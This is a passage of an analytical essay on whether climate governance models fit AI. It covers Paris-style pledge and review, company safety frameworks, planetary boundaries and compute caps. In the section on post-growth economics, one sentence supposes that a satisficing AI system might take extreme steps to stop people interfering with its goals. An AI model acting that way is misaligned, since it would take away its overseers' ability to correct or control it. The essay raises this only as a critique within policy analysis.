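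Every two years, each party reports its emissions and its progress towards its NDC. A team of technical experts reviews the report, and other governments can question the party in a public session. A standing committee may approach a party that fails to submit an NDC or a report, but the treaty requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

Every five years, the parties also assess their collective progress in a global stocktake. The first ended in Dubai in 2023 with a call to move away from fossil fuels. The stocktake does not grade individual countries. Its results are supposed to inform the next round of NDCs, which come two years later.

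The parties' duties differ in legal force:

| What a party does | Is it a legal duty? |
|---|---|
| Submit an NDC every five years | Yes |
| Report emissions and progress | Yes, with more freedom for the poorest states and small islands |
| Take domestic measures aimed at meeting the NDC | Yes, but the treaty does not say how much effort is enough |
| Make each NDC stronger than the last | The text says each one "will" be stronger, and lawyers disputed whether that creates a duty |
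| Meet the target | No |

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice read these duties more strictly than many governments had. It advised that each new NDC must be stronger than the last, that NDCs together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and that states must take measures capable of meeting them. The opinion is not itself binding, and a state that tries seriously but misses its target still does not break the treaty.

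Much of this looseness was deliberate. On the last day of the Paris talks, American negotiators noticed the word "shall" in the draft clause on economy-wide targets for developed countries, and insisted on "should". A binding target would probably have needed Senate approval, which they did not expect to get. This change let President Obama join the agreement, and President Trump twice withdraw from it, without a Senate vote.

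Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* credits countries' freedom to set their own targets with bringing more than 190 parties into the Paris Agreement, whereas Kyoto's jointly negotiated targets had probably put off some large polluters. It also explains that peer pressure may be weak because governments hesitate to criticise others for missing targets when they may miss their own.

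### The record after ten years

Most states were late even in submitting their national pledges (NDCs), a duty that is plainly binding. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, report that 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for NDCs covering the period to 2035. By the end of September 2025, 64 parties had submitted or announced one, and no G20 member had strengthened its 2030 target.

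Each year, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with what the temperature goal requires. Its October 2026 summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), counts new NDCs from about two thirds of countries. If those countries carried them out in full, world emissions in 2035 would be 11–15% below their 2025 level. Staying below 2°C would take a cut of about 24%, and returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century after exceeding it would take a cut of 45%.

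UNEP now considers it too late to limit the overshoot of 1.5°C to a small margin. It projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries deliver their pledges in full and 2.8°C if they continue current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The research group Climate Action Tracker similarly projects 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets and 2.7°C on current policies in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

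Most of the shortfall therefore comes from pledges that are too weak, and only a small part from governments breaking them. If every government met these targets, the world would be only 0.1–0.2°C cooler in 2100 than under current policies. Tandon and Keating note that Turkey and Russia will probably cut emissions by more than they promised, while Britain and Canada will probably miss their more demanding targets. A review based only on whether countries kept their pledges would rank Turkey and Russia above Britain and Canada.

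Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reports that in late October 2026 the United Nations' climate secretariat published its own estimate. It expected the pledges to cut emissions by 6% between 2019 and 2035, compared with the roughly 60% needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. UNEP measured from 2025, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. The secretariat's estimate was well below the previous year's because the United States had since left the Paris Agreement.

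The American withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and no other party has followed. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the US targets adds 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming in 2100, which UNEP rounds to 0.1°C. By comparison, in November 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed a fall of 0.3°C in a year, from 2.6°C to 2.3°C, in the projection for fully implemented pledges (United Nations, *With Costs Falling, Investments Rising, Renewables Are ‘Rewriting the Rules’ of Energy*, 2025). A year later the projection was back at 2.6°C.

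The 2026 climate summit, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, did little to repair this. The hosts proposed an overall "Antalya pact", but the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours because it lacked clear language on curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out. Their publisher, Third World Network, campaigns on behalf of developing countries. About 80 countries signed a separate pledge to get 35% of the energy they use from electricity by 2035.

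A less publicised dispute in Antalya matters more for AI. The EU, Britain, the small island states and others wanted future NDCs to be quantifiable and comparable. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* that India, Egypt and the African and Arab groups defended each state's right to decide what its NDC contains, pointing out that NDCs also cover adaptation and finance. The parties postponed the question, as they had in 2024. Ten years after Paris took effect, they still have not agreed that pledges should be comparable, even though emissions can be measured in a common unit.

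### How much credit Paris deserves

Defenders of the Paris Agreement point to the fall in projected warming since governments adopted it. UNEP's 2025 report calls the agreement "pivotal" and says that the policies in place at its adoption would have led to just under 4°C of warming, against 2.8°C under current policies. A difference of more than a degree would spare a great many people from heat, hunger and flooding. World emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Bill Hare, who heads the think tank Climate Analytics, argues in e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* that the agreement "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations".

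The clearest examples are in national law. In 2019 Britain raised its legal target for 2050 from an 80% cut to net zero, on advice that set out what the Paris goal required. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court struck down part of the country's climate law because it left too much of the cutting until after 2030. The court relied on the fact that the law had adopted the Paris temperature goal as its own, which let a German court enforce an international promise that no foreign government could. In response, the government raised its 2030 target from a 55% cut to 65%.

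Investment has also shifted toward clean energy. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world would invest about $2.2 trillion in it in 2025, twice as much as in oil, gas and coal. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts of 2015. Nearly every government has promised to cut emissions, which may well give some confidence to a company deciding whether to build a battery factory.

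But nobody has shown how much of the improvement Paris caused. Solar panels were already getting cheaper before 2015, and China, which makes most of them, had industrial reasons for expanding production. Tandon and Keating also attribute 0.1°C of the 0.3°C improvement that Guterres welcomed to changes in modelling methods. The timing weakens the defenders' case too. Climate Action Tracker finds that the outlook has hardly changed for five years, so most of the fall in projected warming came before the cycle of increasingly strong pledges had really begun.

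The best argument for Paris is probably that nothing stronger was available. China would not accept binding targets, and the US Senate would not accept them without China. A treaty on Kyoto's model would have left out the two largest emitters, as Kyoto did in practice. Whether this argument also holds for AI depends on whether the main powers would refuse binding limits on AI too, and on how much good a non-binding promise would do.

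### Proposals for a "Paris Agreement for AI"

*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, presented at the National University of Singapore in August 2026, is the paper closest to the Paris design. According to its abstract, imposing goals on states does not get more of them to join, while complete freedom to set goals does not produce results. The paper therefore proposes a hybrid of voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared global goals. States would phase the agreement in and divide it by domain, with allowances and technical help for developing countries. The abstract doesn't specify what a state would pledge.

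This is a real gap, because Paris is already a hybrid of that kind. It has a shared goal, voluntary commitments and peer review, and its results depend on what states choose to commit to. Dividing an AI agreement by domain could help if each domain had its own measure. For medical AI, a state might pledge to have independent testers check every diagnostic system before hospitals use it. A similar pledge for frontier AI might cover every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

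Harvard International Review also leaves the content of the pledges open, and is more doubtful about the Paris model. It warns that states can promise too little and free-ride under such an agreement, and that the United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on emissions. But it sees value in a broad agreement, mainly as a sign that rivals can still cooperate. That was part of Paris's value in 2015, but a mainly symbolic treaty would not limit how anyone builds an AI model.

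Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, is much more specific in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations. She proposes that states agree on common definitions of frontier models and on thresholds above which a model gets closer scrutiny. Developers would have to report incidents and protect their models' weights, the files needed to run a copy. Independent testers would examine systems that pose risks to cybersecurity, biological safety, critical infrastructure or military decisions. Technical bodies would regularly tighten the rules, and political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored them.

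Despite its title, Palacio's proposal takes little from the Paris Agreement. Its common definitions, mandatory duties, regular tightening and consequences for non-compliance are features of the Montreal Protocol, and Palacio takes the emphasis on testing and verification from nuclear treaties. The proposal keeps only Paris's broad membership and commitments that change over time. These differences make it stronger, but they also remove Paris's main attraction, that reluctant governments could join without giving anything up. Palacio describes the proposal as more flexible than a classic treaty but does not explain why the United States or China would accept independent testing of their military AI.

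Perlo takes the climate conferences as a warning because they took 21 years to produce the Paris Agreement, which Perlo calls "a meager pact" with non-binding cuts at its core. Perlo wants governments to begin work at the next AI summit on binding, enforceable agreements to control, limit or adapt to advanced AI, and to draft text that they could adopt quickly if severe risks became real. Perlo does not specify any limits, but argues that governments could agree to negotiate binding agreements on AI before scientists reach a strong consensus, as they did for emissions cuts at the first climate conference in 1995.

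The AI summits had been moving away from binding limits. The Paris summit in February 2025 produced only a vague declaration, which the United States and Britain declined to sign.

Pledges on AI face a more basic difficulty, which is that they have no common unit. Suppose one state promises to test every frontier model before release, another to double its spending on safety research, and a third to require a working shutdown mechanism in all AI agents. Each pledge might be worthwhile, but reviewers could not add them up in a stocktake or compare the total with what safety requires. Climate negotiators can measure emissions in tonnes and warming in degrees, and they still cannot agree to make their pledges comparable. AI negotiators could use training compute as a unit for some purposes, but halving a state's compute would not necessarily halve the danger.

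### The pledges companies already make

Something like pledge and review already exists among AI companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit nine months later. Each company would explain in its framework what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not do so.

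The results resemble those of the NDCs. Some companies missed the deadline, and xAI had only a draft ready. By late 2025 the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Each company chooses its own thresholds and tests, so a "high" risk at one may not match a "high" risk at another. Outside groups have tried to review these frameworks, as Climate Action Tracker does for countries' pledges. In its summer 2025 ratings, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave no company higher than a D for its plans to keep highly advanced AI under control.

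A developer can later drop a demanding pledge, as Anthropic did. The first version of its framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its unilateral commitments to pause with public safety goals and regular reports on risk. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the world might be less safe.

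In effect, Anthropic moved from a Kyoto-style duty to achieve something to a Paris-style duty to publish goals and report on them. Its reason was free-riding. Canada had made a similar complaint when it left Kyoto, which covered neither the United States nor China. The free-riding argument is convenient, since any competitor can use it at any time. But Anthropic's chief executive called for a joint slowdown seven months later, which is consistent with a company that will accept restraint only if its rivals do.

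Company pledges are weaker than national ones in some ways. A state leaving the Paris Agreement has to give a year's notice, while a company can rewrite its framework at any time. A company also answers to investors, who may lose money if it keeps a costly promise. But a company directly controls what its engineers build, whereas a government that pledges to cut emissions has to persuade or compel millions of people.

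Voluntary frameworks have also begun to turn into law, as the defenders of Paris would hope. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Each company still decides what its framework contains. The law goes further than Paris by making companies keep their promises, but like Paris it does little about promises that are too weak. For example, Anthropic was still able to drop its pause commitment a month after the law took effect.

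### When one developer can do the damage

Pledge and review assumes that partial progress is useful, and for emissions it is. If nine out of ten equal emitters cut by 90% and the tenth does nothing, total emissions fall by 81%, regardless of which country is the holdout.

The risk of an AI disaster may not work this way. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 18%. If nine reduce their risk tenfold and the tenth does nothing, the combined risk falls to just under 4%, so voluntary pledges would have achieved a lot. But the developer that refuses to pledge may also be the most reckless. If its risk is 10%, the combined risk starts at 25% and falls only to about 12% when the other nine improve. The nine cannot bring the combined risk below 10% on their own, and it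 may rise if their restraint lets the tenth take the lead.

Delay is also riskier with AI than with climate. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. A wasted round of NDCs therefore does lasting but limited harm, and the next round can still prevent more. Resources' *Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence* points out that some AI experts expect catastrophic risks within the next several years, and that the damage could be irreversible. If they are right, a stocktake held every five years might happen only once before the disaster, or not at all.

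This contrast can be overdrawn. Warming also has irreversible effects, such as the loss of ice sheets, and many harms from AI, such as fraud and biased loan decisions, build up gradually. Pledges that improve with each round could suit those problems well. Safety testing is a young field even for the most severe risks, and governments that honestly reported what they had tried might learn from one another faster than negotiators could agree on a single method.

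The gravest AI dangers also come from far fewer sources than emissions do. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, contrasts billions of emitters with "a handful of frontier labs and a dozen or two states that matter". In Paris, states accepted weak promises in exchange for nearly universal membership, which climate policy needs because emissions come from everywhere. For frontier AI, a strict rule among a few states might achieve more than weak promises from 190, provided the few included every state with a leading developer.

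National pledges therefore look better suited to process rules, such as testing and incident reporting, than to a compute cap or a ban on a dangerous capability, which one determined developer could defeat. The most useful part of Paris for frontier AI may be its binding requirement to report. An AI treaty could oblige states to report every training run above a certain size, developers' tests and any serious incidents. This would not limit what anyone builds, but governments negotiating a common limit would at least know how far each of them already exceeded it.

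## Planetary boundaries: limits proposed by scientists

Governments negotiated Kyoto's limits and chose their own under Paris, so neither set had to match what the climate could withstand. Some scientists instead estimate how much pressure the natural world can take and leave governments to work out how to stay below it. A planetary boundary is a limit they propose for human pressure on one Earth-system process. Earth-system processes are large natural processes, such as the circulation of nitrogen, that help keep the planet habitable.

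AI uses energy and materials, so it adds to the pressure on the existing planetary boundaries. The concept of a boundary could also serve as a template for limiting how capable AI systems become, independent of their ecological effects.

### How scientists build a boundary

The idea of ecological limits became prominent in the 1970s with *The Limits to Growth*, a report that used a computer model to project economic collapse as resources ran out. According to *Ecological limits*, sceptics replied that technology would find more resources and use them better. The modellers then doubled the assumed stock of resources, but the model still projected collapse, this time from pollution. Planetary boundaries mostly address the concern that people will overload natural systems before they run out of raw materials.

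Rockström, Steffen and colleagues introduced the concept in *Planetary Boundaries* (2009). Their reference point is the Holocene, the relatively stable period since the last ice age in which people developed farming and cities. They claim only that societies have come to depend on the Holocene climate, not that it was the best possible one.

For each process, the scientists chose a control variable, the measured quantity in which they would state the limit. They wanted one that was measurable and captured as much of the process as possible. Next they estimated where a threshold might lie, a point beyond which the process could change abruptly. Since the evidence never gave a single value, they defined a zone of uncertainty and set the boundary at its lower, cautious end.

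People set a boundary by deciding how far to stay from a threshold, which is a property of nature. Two people who agree completely on the evidence could still want different boundaries because one is more willing to take a risk.

For climate change, the main control variable is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Evidence from the past 65 million years suggested that the Earth was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell below about 450 parts per million (ppm), give or take 100. The level at which the ice sheets become unstable could therefore lie between 350 and 550 ppm, and the scientists set the boundary at 350.

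The air held about 280 ppm of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, so the 350 ppm boundary allowed a rise of 70 ppm. WMO's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026) puts the 2025 average at 426.8 ppm, a rise of about 147 ppm and more than twice the allowance. According to Thompson's *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* (2026), the concentration passed 350 ppm in 1987. Scientists proposed the boundary 22 years later, in 2009.

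Nothing dramatic happened in 1987, and the method doesn't imply that it should have. Katherine Richardson, an Earth-system scientist at the University of Copenhagen, compared crossing a boundary to having high blood pressure, which raises the risk of a heart attack but doesn't guarantee one.

A 2015 update lowered the upper end of the zone from 550 to 450 ppm, which Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* gives as the start of high risk. Today's CO2 concentration is 38% of the way through the original zone but 77% of the way through the revised one.

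Climate change has a second control variable, the extra heat that human activity traps, measured in watts per square metre. The boundary is 1 watt, and the original zone ended at 1.5. The current figure is about 3, which Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026) places deep in the high-risk zone, but carbon dioxide alone has not yet reached its high-risk line. How severe climate change appears therefore depends partly on which quantity one measures, even though scientists understand the process well.

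### The nine processes

Rockström and colleagues named nine processes and proposed numerical limits for the seven they felt able to quantify. The table below gives their limits and, in the right-hand column, the latest status from the annual *Planetary Health Check* of Germany's Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, as reported by Sangomla (2026) in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*.

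| Process | Limit proposed in 2009 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 350 ppm of carbon dioxide, and/or 1 watt per square metre of extra heating | High risk |
| Loss of biodiversity | 10 extinctions a year per million species | High risk |
| Nitrogen and phosphorus cycles | 35 million tonnes of nitrogen a year taken from the air; phosphorus flow to the sea at 10 times the natural rate | High risk |
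| Chemical pollution, now "novel entities" | None | High risk |
| Change in land use | 15% of ice-free land under crops | Increasing risk |
| Freshwater use | 4,000 cubic kilometres a year | Increasing risk |
| Ocean acidification | Seawater keeps at least 80% of its pre-industrial saturation with aragonite, a mineral in many shells | Increasing risk |
| Fine particles in the air | None | Safe globally, exceeded in some regions such as South Asia |
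| Loss of stratospheric ozone | 5% below the pre-industrial level | Safe |

Humanity has exceeded seven of the nine boundaries. According to *Ecology, ethology, and evolution in the Anthropocene*, the number was three in 2009, four by 2015 and later six. Ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025.

Part of this increase comes from changes in measurement. In 2015 scientists began to judge land use by how much forest remained instead of how much land was under crops, and they did not set a limit for chemical pollution until 2022. Still, Thompson reports that all seven are now at their worst recorded values, so there is little doubt that conditions are getting worse.

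Industry makes far too many chemicals for anyone to set a safe amount for each. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson et al., 2023) instead bases its limit for chemical pollution on the share of synthetic chemicals that companies release without adequate safety testing, and sets that limit at zero. This is an unusual limit because it is a rule about process, and it doesn't require anyone to know how much pollution the planet can absorb. It is probably the closest thing in the framework to a limit on AI.

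Ozone is the clearest success among the nine. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), an interactive companion to the Potsdam assessment, credits the worldwide ban on ozone-destroying chemicals and calls it proof that people can defend these limits by acting together. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, long before scientists proposed the ozone boundary. The success is therefore evidence that a treaty can keep the world inside a boundary, but it doesn't show that publishing a boundary leads to a treaty.

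### Influence without legal force

Planetary boundaries are not legally binding. No treaty requires states to stay within the nine limits, or within a reasonable national share of them. Scientists can revise a boundary in a journal article without government approval.

The 1992 climate convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but it gives no figure for that level. When governments agreed on numbers in Paris, they chose limits on temperature. A duty to return to 350 ppm would have required them to remove carbon dioxide from the air on an enormous scale, since the concentration had already reached about 400 ppm.

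At the United Nations' Rio+20 conference on sustainable development in 2012, negotiators considered endorsing planetary boundaries but left them out of the final text. Some developing countries feared that a limit on global resource use would become a reason to hold back their growth.

The concept has had more success in setting general aims. The European Union's environment programme, which took legal effect in 2022, has the goal that by 2050 people "live well, within the planetary boundaries", but the programme itself doesn't turn the nine limits into duties for member states. Switzerland's environment agency commissioned a study of the country's fair share of several boundaries, and in 2020 Amsterdam adopted a city strategy partly inspired by them. Some companies also use the framework to set environmental targets.

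A planetary boundary can therefore shape governments' stated goals. To bind governments, both a planetary boundary and an AI limit proposed by scientists would have to become treaty obligations.

### What critics object to

Many of the processes have no known global threshold. Cutting down a forest can ruin a river basin, but scientists know of no percentage of cropland at which the whole Earth suddenly changes. In *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis*, published by the Breakthrough Institute in 2012, Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist argued that this was true of six of the nine processes. They thought global limits on these six could be misleading, because the effects of using more land or water depend on where people do it, and the benefits may exceed the harm.

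Rockström and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They distinguished processes with a global threshold from slower ones, such as land-use change, which have no known global threshold but can cause many local collapses or make crossing a threshold elsewhere more likely. For these, they set the limit at a distance from a level they judged dangerous. This is reasonable, but it means that a boundary on land use is a different sort of claim from one on ice sheets, and a single count of "seven out of nine" does not show the difference.

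Other ecologists worry that a limit can encourage damage below it. If a government reads "safe" as permission, it may allow steady decline up to the limit. William Schlesinger raised this concern in a 2009 commentary, *Thresholds Risk Prolonged Degradation*. It would apply to AI too, since a developer whose model falls just under a compute cap might see little reason to test it.

Critics also object that experts make political choices when they set boundaries. Rockström and colleagues accept that choosing a safe distance involves "normative judgments" about risk, and they call their limits "rough, first estimates only". As a first guess, they set the nitrogen limit at about a quarter of the nitrogen people were then taking from the air. A 2015 revision raised it from 35 to 62 million tonnes a year, a very large change for farmers.

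Experts must also decide whom a limit should protect. *Diagnosing earth's tipping points* reports that the planet can tolerate more air pollution and slightly more warming than people can, so limits that account for health and justice must be stricter. It projects that 2°C of warming would expose two billion people to lethal heat. A boundary that kept the ice sheets stable could still leave many of those people in danger.

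Ulrich Brand, Barbara Muraca, Éric Pineault and colleagues take the objection further in *From Planetary to Societal Boundaries* (2021). They accept that the ecological crisis is real, but object to treating "humanity" as a single actor that crosses limits. Some groups cause far more of the damage than others, and an economy that depends on growth keeps pushing them to do so. They propose "societal boundaries", limits that societies set for themselves through democratic debate, including limits on wealth and on the power to exploit others.

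Defenders of planetary boundaries can reply that a vote cannot change how ice responds to heat. The two approaches are compatible if scientists estimate the danger and the public decides how much risk to accept. But societal boundaries don't remove the free-rider problem, since a country that democratically limits itself cannot bind other countries.

The division of labour would be harder to arrange for AI because the companies that a limit would restrict have much of the expertise on frontier models and most of the access to them. If those companies' researchers chose the control variable and set the zone of uncertainty, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that the cautious end of the zone was really cautious.

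A global limit also doesn't determine how states should divide it. The 2009 nitrogen limit comes to a little over 4 kilograms for each person alive today. A country with 4% of the world's people and 10% of its farmland would get 1.4 million tonnes if states divided the total by population, and 3.5 million if they divided it by farmland. Scientists can't settle which division is fair by measuring the nitrogen cycle.

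*A Welfare Economic Approach to Planetary Boundaries* (2023), by Michael Sureth, Matthias Kalkuhl, Ottmar Edenhofer and colleagues, including Rockström, treats the amount of pressure that a boundary still allows as a global commons, a shared resource that anyone can use and that everyone together can exhaust. Economists can then analyze the costs and benefits of a limit and look for the cheapest way to stay within it. As Kyoto's negotiators found, somebody also has to divide the commons and stop others from taking more than their share.

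The idea of a commons describes AI's electricity or carbon budgets well, but dangerous capabilities less well. If the world could safely absorb a certain amount of risk from AI, states could in theory divide that risk among themselves, but a single badly controlled model could use up the whole amount.

### Fitting AI within ecological limits

The existing boundaries apply to AI through its use of electricity, water and minerals. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) connect those limits with the risks of AI itself. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which rejects rising national income as a goal for rich countries.

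The paper uses the "Doughnut", a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its outer ring represents the planetary boundaries, and its inner ring represents basic needs such as health, education and work. An economy is in the safe and just space between the rings if everyone has enough and consumption stays within the planet's limits. O'Neill and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which AI improves health and education but worsens employment and inequality, and reduces pressure on land but adds to climate change and water use.

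O'Neill and colleagues recommend caps on resources because efficiency alone may not reduce total use. When something becomes cheaper, people tend to use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of self-driving technology, which cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by about 21% on average. Yet autonomous electric vehicles may emit about 8% more than ordinary ones once manufacturing and extra travel are counted. A cap limits total use however cheap each journey or calculation becomes. For AI, O'Neill and colleagues suggest limits on data centres' energy use, or "compute budgets".

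Such budgets would be easier to justify on ecological grounds than as protection against dangerous models. As chips improve, the same amount of electricity powers more calculations each year. A company could also train a very dangerous model within its budget by serving fewer customers, because a single training run takes only a small share of data centres' annual electricity use. A Kyoto-style cap on a state's total compute would have a similar problem.

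O'Neill and colleagues also argue that an economy that pursues endless growth will build AI that pursues it too, possibly at humanity's expense. They would replace optimising with "satisficing", which means meeting several needs at once without pushing any one goal to an extreme. They suggest that a system told to get everyone into the Doughnut is less likely to end in disaster than one told to maximise national income.

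Salvador Pueyo made an earlier version of the argument in *Growth, Degrowth, and the Challenge of Artificial Superintelligence* (2018). Pueyo imagined AI that surpasses people emerging in a free-market economy. Firms would hand their decisions to machines that pursued profit better than any manager could, and firms that held back would lose out to competitors. Eventually even the owners might become unnecessary. Pueyo saw some hope in this, because it would give economic elites a selfish reason to support a different system.

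The point about competition is persuasive and close to what other writers say about racing between AI companies. The step from the economy's goals to the machine's goals is weaker. Developers do not train their models to raise national income, and a model could become dangerous in a cooperative or a government laboratory if its training went wrong. Satisficing isn't automatically safe either, because a system that must keep ten quantities above a minimum could still take extreme steps to prevent anyone from interfering with them. Changing the economic system is also a lot to ask of a treaty, especially one that has to take effect within a few years.

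Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, propose adding AI's heat to the framework as a tenth boundary. They assume that the world is 0.3°C short of 1.5°C of warming and that each degree takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules. The remaining allowance is then:

0.3 × 4.76 × 10²³ ≈ 1.42 × 10²³ joules

The Earth currently gains about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. At that rate, the allowance would run out in 6.5 years, after which they expect an irreversible ecological collapse. They warn that uncontrolled growth in AI could shorten this to four or five years.

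These figures do not support a boundary for AI. Greenhouse gases cause most of the heat gain, and Zhu and Zhu themselves describe AI's direct heat as a minor factor at present. All human energy use is roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, less than 3% of the gain, and data centres use only a small part of that. Their figures also imply warming of about 0.46°C per decade, well above the observed rate of roughly 0.25°C. Warming of 1.5°C is not a known point of collapse either. The emissions from AI's power supply already count toward the climate boundary, so a separate limit on AI's heat would add little.

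Pérez-Ortiz wants developers to treat ecological limits as "first-class design constraints". The proposal is a philosophy of research in which engineers consider a system's wider effects from the start, rather than a treaty rule. A state could encourage that through funding, but it would be much harder to define as a duty that one government could accuse another of breaking.

### A safe operating space for AI capability

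A boundary could instead limit the capabilities themselves. The appeal is clear to anyone worried about an AI catastrophe, since *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* already describes planetary boundaries as one accepted way of thinking about existential risks. Governments would set the limit by asking what level of capability the world can manage, rather than what each state is willing to promise.

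Suppose the process scientists choose is AI models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help, and the control variable is training compute. After studying existing models, they conclude that the ability becomes unmanageable between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP. They follow Rockström and colleagues and set the boundary at the low end of that range, 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training compute has advantages for this purpose because it is a single number, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and it broadly tracks what models can do. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law on frontier developers uses 10²⁶. These thresholds only determine who has extra duties, whereas some draft AI treaties would use similar numbers as caps.

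But compute is a less stable measure than parts per million of carbon dioxide. Training compute produces more capability as researchers find better methods, whereas a given amount of carbon dioxide will trap as much heat in 2040 as it would under the same conditions today. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. That is about a 2.8-fold improvement per year, though their range runs from less than two to more than five.

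Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a starting date. If efficiency triples every year, a cap of *C* on actual compute allows effective compute of *C* × 3ᵗ after *t* years. To hold effective compute constant, governments would have to cut the cap to *C* ÷ 3ᵗ.

| Years after the start | Effective compute under a fixed cap of 10²⁶ FLOP | Cap needed to keep effective compute constant |
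|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 4.1 × 10²³ |

After two years, developers who fully obeyed the cap could train models with nine times the effective compute the cap originally allowed. If the danger began at 10²⁷, the safety margin would be gone in a little over two years. Even if it began at 10²⁸, the most optimistic end of the range, the margin would last just over four years.

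A fixed cap would still slow the growth of effective compute. O'Neill and colleagues report that the training compute of frontier models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, or grew about 4.5-fold a year. If that continued alongside a threefold gain in efficiency each year, effective compute would grow about 180-fold in two years, compared with ninefold under the cap. The cap might also slow the search for better methods, because developers could no longer test them on larger models. It would therefore provide more time, but it would not mark a level at which it is safe to stay, as a planetary boundary is supposed to do.

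Governments could keep lowering the cap by votes like those under the Montreal Protocol, but inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller computers in ever more places. After five years the cap in the example would be 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and many more companies and universities can afford a training run of that size than one of 10²⁶. The Montreal Protocol did not face this problem, because the amount of CFCs needed to do the same damage did not fall by a factor of ten every two years.

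Besides using better methods, developers can raise a model's abilities after training by giving it tools or more time to work on each answer, without adding to its training compute. The choice of training data also matters, as Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's data showed. Two models just under the same compute cap could therefore have very different abilities.

Scientists could instead measure dangerous abilities directly, for example by the share of realistic break-ins that a model completes. Such a score would not go out of date when training methods improved, but scientists could obtain it only once the model existed, and it could change with the tools that testers gave the model. The rule for untested chemicals may be a better guide. Applied to AI, it would set a boundary of zero frontier models that companies use or release without adequate testing. Governments would still have to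 agree on what counts as adequate and what to do with a model that fails.

AI also has no equivalent of the Holocene, which gives Earth scientists a record of more than 10,000 years in which conditions stayed within a certain range and societies survived. Powerful AI models have existed for only a few years and have kept changing during that time. The absence of a catastrophe so far is some evidence that the models people have already used widely will not cause one, but it is much weaker evidence about the next models.

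### When nobody knows where the line is

The economists Barrett and Dannenberg tested how groups behave when they face a dangerous threshold. For *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), they recruited 400 students in Germany to play a game in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version. The students played for real money and could discuss targets only by submitting non-binding proposals and pledges.

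Each player could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15 from a separate fund.

In one version, the players knew the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. Contributing 15 chips cost a player €6. If the other nine each contributed 15, a player who gave nothing would save that €6 but lose €15 from the fund and the €0.75 their own chips would have earned them. Contributing was therefore in a player's own interest as long as they trusted the others to contribute, and most groups reached the threshold or came very close.

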